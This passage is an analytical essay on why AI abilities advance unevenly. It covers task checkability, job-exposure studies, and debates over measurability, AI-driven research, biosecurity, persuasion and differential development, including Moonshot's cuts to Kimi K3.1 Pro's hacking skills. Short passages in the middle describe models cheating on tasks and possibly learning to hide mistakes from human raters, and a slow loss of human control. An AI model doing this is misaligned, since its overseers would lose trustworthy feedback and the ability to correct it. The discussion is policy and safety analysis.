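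This suggests that the general factor extends beyond mathematics and code. However, a language model judged the answers. If its scores favored one model's style, that model would do well on every activity, which would look like general ability.

### Eight tasks that pull the axes apart

Another approach is to choose tasks at the strong end of one axis and the weak end of another. The ratings in the middle four columns are the author's judgement, not measurements.

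| Task | Easy to check? | Recorded data | Time for a person | Physical? | AI's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a research-level theorem | Yes | Plenty | Months | No | Hundreds of open problems solved |
| Learn an unfamiliar puzzle game | Yes | Little | Minutes | No | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Pack car parts on a production line | Yes | Little | Seconds | Yes | 96% in a proof of concept |
| Invent a training technique | Partly: each trial is slow | Some | Months | No | 15% of a human technique's gain |
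| Tidy an unfamiliar kitchen | Partly: someone has to look | Little | Minutes | Yes | 12% of household tasks in 2025 |
| Answer everyday questions in a language with little text | Partly: needs a native speaker | Little | Seconds | No | Up to 37 points less accurate in 2025 |
| Design a useful test of AI | No | Some | Days | No | Borderline |
| Judge a philosophical argument | No | Plenty | Minutes | No | Worse than people |

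How easy a task is to check fits these results best. The three tasks that are easy to check have little else in common, but AI does well at all of them. Task length fits badly, since AI can prove theorems that would take a person months but struggles to judge arguments that a person could judge in minutes. The amount of available data fits little better, because philosophers have written far more about arguments than anyone has about a newly invented game. Whether a task is physical also fits badly, since packing parts and tidying kitchens are both physical but have very different results.

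This is only modest evidence for checkability. Anyone who already knows the results can easily see a pattern in eight tasks, and some of the ratings are debatable. For example, a camera could check fairly well whether a kitchen is tidy. If tidying a kitchen were rated "yes", AI would have failed at an easily checked task.

The kitchen example suggests that the axis is better described as how easily developers can get large numbers of scored attempts at a task. The strongest results are on tasks where this is easy. Training a model by trial and error requires many attempts and a way to score them. Developers can run a puzzle game millions of times, and a factory robot handles the same parts all day, but nobody has a million different kitchens to practise in. This description combines checkability with the amount of data, if "data" includes practice that developers can generate.

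### Different reasons an answer is hard to check

Checkability may also combine several properties. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested how well language models could check answers. Relative to their ability to solve the problems, the models were especially good at checking answers to Sudoku, logic puzzles and some mathematics. One can check a Sudoku just by looking for repeated digits, but checking the date of an obscure battle from memory requires already knowing the date.

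Answers may also be hard to check because necessary information is missing. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the prompt removes. Suppose a client will accept only one of eight equally likely slogans. If the brief rules out four, it removes one of three bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is one third. Asking the client a question might rule out two more and raise the ceiling to two thirds. But if the final choice depends on the client's mood that day, no further question will help.

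Majumdar's evidence is that the best scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near 100%. This evidence is not very strong, because judges may be reluctant to give full marks for writing. It is still useful to distinguish missing context from the client's mood, because better notes would help only with missing context. Missing context also makes ordinary office work messy, so the axes of checkability and working conditions overlap.

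People can also recognise good work without being able to say why it is good. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) studied 28 tasks, including predicting which jokes an online forum would remove. It estimated how much of people's shared preferences they could put into words and how much a check could verify. The two shares had a correlation of 0.63 across tasks. Some of that correlation is automatic, because anything a check can verify can also be put into words. But a task that is easy to describe in a rubric may still be hard to check with a program.

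### Predictions for whole occupations

Several recent studies use properties of tasks to predict which jobs AI will affect. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used a language model to rate 17,951 tasks from a US government database by how easily developers could train AI to do them with reinforcement learning. The 43.9% of tasks that require a body scored zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how reliably someone can verify the result, how easily a computer can simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives.

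A single component explained 69% of the variation in these properties, and all eight contributed to it in the same direction. Tasks that are easy to verify, for example, also tend to be easy to simulate and to give quick feedback. This is the most direct evidence that several task axes are one axis. But the same model rated all eight properties together, so an overall judgment that a task suited AI may have raised every rating. Two other models produced very similar rankings of occupations, but their ratings could have been skewed in the same way.

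Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink then compared their index with an older one that measures whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The correlation was 0.91 across all occupations but fell to 0.38 when they left out physical tasks. Most of the agreement therefore came from jobs such as dishwashing, which score low on both indexes. Among digital tasks, the indexes differ most on research, engineering and writing, where a model can save time but its work is hard to verify. Physicality thus seems to be a separate axis from the properties that make digital work easy to train models on.

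Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, rates a similar set of tasks on different properties derived from Moravec's paradox, such as how much data is available and how much a worker relies on knowledge that is hard to put into words. Management is among the most exposed occupations in Schaal's index, but executives are the least exposed level of seniority in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's, because their results are subjective and their working environment is hard to simulate.

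Economists have built models around both explanations. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), automated work produces data that improves AI at the same task and at related ones. Automation can then spread to tasks with little data of their own, but the last tasks take a very long time to automate. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of human checking to fall much more slowly than the cost of doing the work.

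Suppose two tasks each cost $100 to do, and checking the result costs $1 for the first and $20 for the second. The totals are $101 and $120, so the second costs about 1.2 times as much. If AI cuts the cost of doing each task to $1 and checking costs stay the same, the totals fall to $2 and $21, and the second costs more than ten times as much. How easily a result can be checked could therefore matter more as AI improves, even if AI becomes equally good at both tasks.

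### What workers say about AI's answers

The best evidence about ordinary work fits the checkability account less well. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated language models' answers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from their own fields. Across all 41 models, 60% of answers were good enough to use without changes.

Workers accepted models' answers at similar rates in computing and mathematics (55.6%), management (56.0%), and arts, design and media (57.4%). If checkability determined success, one would expect the highest rate in computing and mathematics. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most fields, which suggests that work without an automatic check was not falling further behind.

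Task length affected success less than it did in METR's software tasks. If the success rate was 60% at one length, it fell to about 53% for tasks ten times as long. It would have fallen to about 34% with the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

These results have limits too. Programmers may be harder to please than managers, and people may approve answers without noticing mistakes. The tasks included all the information needed, and the models could use at most 700 words, so the survey excluded the long agentic work where practice with automatic checks may help most. It also covered only models up to the third quarter of 2025.

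Repeating the survey with models from 2027 would test the rival indexes. If a task's suitability for reinforcement learning determines how fast AI improves at it, models should progress faster on payroll and order processing than on the work of chief executives. If they improve just as fast on both, either skills carry over well between tasks or developers have found other ways to train the models.

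## Which imbalance matters most

Grue_Slinky asked in 2019 why anyone should worry about measurability more than the other axes. One early commenter expected deep learning to eventually overcome the other weaknesses on the list. The commenter also expected models to learn to do what people mean instead of what people measure, but thought this prediction was the most likely to fail.

### What has happened to the 2019 gaps

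The prediction about the other gaps has mostly held up. A shortage of labelled data is no longer much of an obstacle in written work, though it still is in work on recessions and neglected languages. Causal reasoning has had fewer direct tests, but the best models now do well on ARC-AGI-3, where players find out what each key does by pressing it. Models, like statisticians, still can't tell what a treatment does from the records of patients who chose it themselves, unless they make assumptions that the records don't confirm.

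Progress on doing what people mean has been less even, since some current models rarely cheat and others still cheat often. The other weaknesses shrink as models become more capable, because they concern what AI can do. This one may not, because it also depends partly on what AI is trying to do, and a more capable model with the wrong aim may pursue that aim more effectively.

The usual way of fixing such problems may also stop working. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of a software executive who rewards staff for reducing the number of error messages. The staff fix some faults and hide others, so the executive's dashboard improves while customers are no better off. Over time, the product probably gets worse because nobody sees the hidden faults and repairs them. Training on human feedback could have the same effect if models learn to hide their mistakes from the raters.

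People do sometimes discover hidden faults, though. YouTube's recommendation system at first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. The harm becomes permanent only if something, such as the dependence and resistance that Clarke describes, also stops people from making such changes.

On AXRP, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This estimate allows for the chance that people succeed. If they failed as badly as possible, he would expect a loss of close to 100%. The 10% or 20% covers every kind of alignment failure, so the slow failure in Part I accounts for only some of it.

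The 2019 reply describes a world in which everyone alive leads a great life but humanity loses more than 99% of the future's potential value, because people no longer have much control over the future. Its author had discussed this with about six people, all of whom instead imagined that daily life would get worse too. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would hardly call the world in the reply a catastrophe.

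### AI research

AI's ability to do AI research could determine how long every other gap in its abilities lasts. Toner describes a common view that once AI can automate AI research, it will get good at everything it is bad at by doing the research itself. She does not share this confidence, but says the view's supporters may be right. If they are, anyone worried about the long-term future should concentrate on whether AI is safe when that process begins, and on who controls it.

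If they are wrong and some gaps never close, faster AI research could still be dangerous. Suppose a new kind of attack appears every 12 months, and defending against it takes six months of AI research and another six for hospitals and governments to apply the results. Defenders finish just as the next attack appears. If AI research doubles in speed, attacks appear every six months, but each defence still takes nine months (three of research and six of human work). Defenders would never catch up, even though they have the same AI as the attackers.

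METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its rate of improvement makes this more than a thought experiment, although the acceleration may not continue.

### Attack

The case for ranking the imbalance between attack and defence first is that some harms cannot be undone. A company can restore its files after most cyberattacks, but nobody can reverse a pandemic that has killed billions of people. The risk of permanent harm also adds up over time. If each year brings a 1% chance of an attack that ends civilisation, the chance of one within 50 years is 39%.

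In *Preparing for Launch*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Burga and Hwang take as their main example a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a deadly, extremely contagious virus. They think parts of biosecurity favour the attacker, because defences would take longer to deploy than the worst pandemics take to spread. In cybersecurity, by contrast, defenders can deploy the same AI quickly, so speeding up defence may be enough.

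This gap could last, since better AI does little to speed up vaccine trials and factories. The main doubt is how likely the worst attacks are. Most would cause terrible but temporary harm, and the 2026 laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI.

### Persuasion

Persuasion matters mostly because it affects how people deal with other problems. If a government relies on a bad proxy or ignores the danger of a new virus, voters can correct it only if they can tell good arguments from bad ones. An AI that makes people worse at this could make these and other mistakes last longer.

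Single conversations with AI have mostly temporary effects, but people who take advice from AI every day may be easier to influence. In her October 2025 talk, Toner asked who in the audience used AI for advice on important things in their work or lives, and almost everyone raised a hand. This was an AI conference, so the general public probably relied on AI less.

The damage from persuasion could be reversible, since people can change their minds and AI can also talk them out of false beliefs. Persuasion is most dangerous when it leads people to make a choice they can't take back, such as giving one ruler or AI system permanent control.

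### Philosophy

If people make permanent choices before they know what is worth choosing, an AI that obeys them perfectly will still carry out their mistakes. Convergence Analysis quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that a good outcome depends partly on solving certain problems in value theory, the study of what is good and why, before anyone builds the first advanced AI.

According to Tomasik in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, what matters is how much wisdom people gain for each step in technology, and slower growth may let them gain more. He imagines that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology quickly enough to reach the verge of advanced AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved along the way, but less than they did over the following centuries, so the builders would have made worse decisions. He compares this to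 crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

Tomasik considers several objections. Economic and military competition may leave little room for reflection, though he replies that ideas such as those of the founders of the major religions have changed history before. If only the most careful people slow down, the careless ones will decide what happens. Waiting could also make things worse if it allows time for another cold war.

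The stakes also depend on how many people need to get the answers right. *Better Futures*, an essay series from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether trade and compromise could produce a good future if only some people aim at the good. If a minority cared about the welfare of digital minds and everyone else were indifferent, the minority could pay the others to treat such minds well, as long as nobody had already made the rules permanent.

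### The order in which abilities arrive

Toner's view does not depend on any single axis. She thinks people pay too much attention to where AI will end up and too little to the order in which its abilities arrive, the time between them and how intensively people can use each one. Her analogy is a box of fluid that is hot at the bottom and cold at the top. The fluid goes through a long period of swirling hot and cold patches before it reaches an even temperature.

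Suppose that by 2035 AI will be able both to design dangerous viruses and to detect new outbreaks cheaply. If detection arrives in 2029 and design in 2033, governments have four years to set up monitoring before AI can design such viruses. If the order is reversed, the world is exposed to AI-designed viruses for four years without cheap detection. The second path is far more dangerous, even though both lead to the same abilities by 2035. Toner adds that the order affects who gains power, which affects what people develop next.

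This explains how a temporary gap can have permanent effects, which weakens the case for looking only at gaps that will last. It gives less guidance about where to act, because ten abilities can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders and someone still has to decide which few of those orders matter.

### How quickly people adopt AI

Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor think that all these arguments give too much weight to what AI can do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use those products. Because the later stages are slow, they expect AI's large effects to take decades even if progress in methods speeds up enormously.

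Electricity is one of their main examples. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, it barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how people worked. AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

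If they are right, people will have time to notice problems and respond, and the best policy is to make society more resilient. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies such as electricity, which never helped to invent a better version of itself.

Adoption speeds also differ between uses. Caution slows adoption by hospitals more than by criminals, and AI companies can use their own models in research before releasing them. Slow adoption may therefore protect people from sudden unemployment, but it may also widen the gap between attack and defence, and the gap between AI research and everything that depends on public institutions.

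### The premises behind the disagreement

The positions differ mainly in what they assume about the future, so evidence could decide between some of them.

| What matters most | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | More capable models don't automatically have better aims | New models rarely cheat, even on tasks their developers did not prepare for |
| AI research | Research keeps accelerating despite limits on computing power and judgement | Progress returns to its earlier rate |
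| Attack | Some attacks do permanent harm, and defences take years to deploy | Monitoring and stockpiles are in place before the attacks become possible |
| Persuasion | People have no reliable way to check what AI tells them | True claims keep their advantage as models become more persuasive |
| Philosophy | Permanent choices are coming soon, and more time would improve them | Governments can keep the most important choices open |
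| Order and timing | Abilities arrive far enough apart for the order to matter | They arrive within weeks of each other |
| Adoption | The most important uses depend on slow organisations | Attackers and AI companies cause large changes without them |

Much of the disagreement is about how long gaps will last and whether people can undo mistakes. Someone who expects AI to close every gap within two years should worry most about AI research, while someone who expects gaps to last for decades has more reason to study adoption and the order in which abilities arrive. If mistakes are usually reversible, resilience is a good general policy, but it doesn't help after extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

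The arguments about measurability and philosophy are also the hardest to test, which may make them seem more worrying than they should. In a short forum post, bgarfinkel observes that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. When someone first hears of such a risk, a 10% chance of disaster may be a reasonable guess. If that guess is well calibrated, learning the truth would have a 90% chance of showing that no disaster was coming, but when a risk is too vague for anyone to learn the truth, the estimate stays at 10%.

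On present evidence, the strongest case is for attack outpacing defence, particularly in biology. The harm could be permanent, the obstacles to defence are physical, and the argument needs no assumptions about what AI wants. A lack of feedback is the most plausible common cause of several gaps. It would be a mistake to choose only one, because biological defence needs vaccines, which better feedback does not produce and which do not show whether a model has good aims.

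### Changing the order on purpose

Whether people can change a gap matters as much to a funder as how dangerous the gap is. Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002 partly because he thought a profitable technology would be extremely hard to ban completely in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, at least if the technology doesn't need rare materials or large factories.

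His exception is important for AI. Training the most advanced models requires scarce chips and enormous data centres, which governments can control, but running a model that someone else has trained and released requires much less hardware.

Nuclear weapons also need rare materials, and controls on them have worked better than many people expected. Fist and colleagues recall that John F. Kennedy warned in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Only France and China acquired them in that time, and four more countries have since.

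In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed Bostrom's idea by distinguishing three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies reduce the harm it does, and substitutes provide the same benefits with less risk. For a dangerous virus used in research, these might be a more secure laboratory, a vaccine, and a harmless virus that researchers can use to study the same question.

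Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called for "defensive acceleration" in 2023. He worried that new technology could cause a disaster and that governments would respond by concentrating power or abandoning democracy. He therefore favoured defences that do not depend on central control, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

Fist and colleagues apply these ideas to AI's uneven abilities. They expect AI to advance fastest in fields where people can easily convert knowledge into text or similar data, check solutions quickly and put them to use. People can use this pattern to predict which dangers will come first. They can also change it, for instance by releasing scientific data that government agencies and universities keep on their own hard drives. In biology, Fist and colleagues would combine faster defences with controls on dangerous materials,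 including checks on customers who order synthetic DNA.

In 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought proposed speeding up AI tools that help people judge evidence, reach agreements and deal with particular risks. A good tool for checking arguments could help with several axes at once, unlike a vaccine. Toner thinks uneven progress makes such work more urgent. Defenders could wait for better models if all of AI's abilities advanced together, but if they don't, the useful ones may be among the last to arrive unless people push them forward now.

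Slowing progress also has downsides. Fist and colleagues criticise the original idea of differential development for focusing on risk and neglecting what people lose when progress stalls. They cite a list of medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. A policy that delayed all of them by a year would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.045 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people alive today. That is a small reduction, but nobody can measure changes in extinction risk that precisely.

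### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to make one model worse at hacking without weakening its other skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to release the weights. Moonshot then compared models on its own test of how well they exploit real software flaws.

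| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. If these gains took three months at a steady rate, the cuts set the model back by about two weeks.

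The improvement came mostly from general training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model is built on the same base as K3 but had much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Skills from ordinary programming probably carried over to hacking, which would explain why removing attack material had a limited effect.

DeepSeek's model reduces the benefit further, because criminals can use whichever open-weight model is best. The best score among these models was 85.7%, and it would have been 90.5% without Moonshot's cuts, so the cuts lowered it by 4.8 points rather than 9.5. Users can also train an open-weight model on the missing material.

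But the cuts don't seem to have hurt K3.1 Pro's coding much. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Constantin gives no coding score for the version without the cuts, so they may have lowered it slightly. If DeepSeek and other companies made similar cuts, criminals would have no better open-weight model to switch to.

### Whether general progress swamps steering

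The Kimi figures support a common objection to differential development, that general progress overwhelms any attempt to steer it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on one of its hacking tests. Closed models have since made progress on it, and open-weight models are following quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives AISI's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind. On this view, holding back one model by two weeks makes little difference.

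The reply is that steering only has to change the order in which capabilities arrive, without stopping progress. Suppose defensive tools become twice as good every year, and a government programme makes them 1.5 times as good as they would otherwise be. This puts them seven months ahead of schedule (log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 years). The tools keep doubling every year with or without the programme, so the lead stays at seven months. That could be enough time to protect hospitals and power stations before criminals get the next generation of attack tools, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing.

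Faster progress does shrink the lead. If tools double in quality every four months, the same programme puts them only a little over two months ahead. Hospitals won't install updates three times as fast, so the objection gets stronger as AI research accelerates.

The lead also lasts only if later tools benefit from the programme. Moonshot would have to remove attack material from each new model separately, whereas a public dataset for finding software flaws can help train many generations of defensive models. Screening DNA orders and cleaning indoor air are more durable still, because both keep working when someone releases a better model. Attackers may look for ways around the screening, however.
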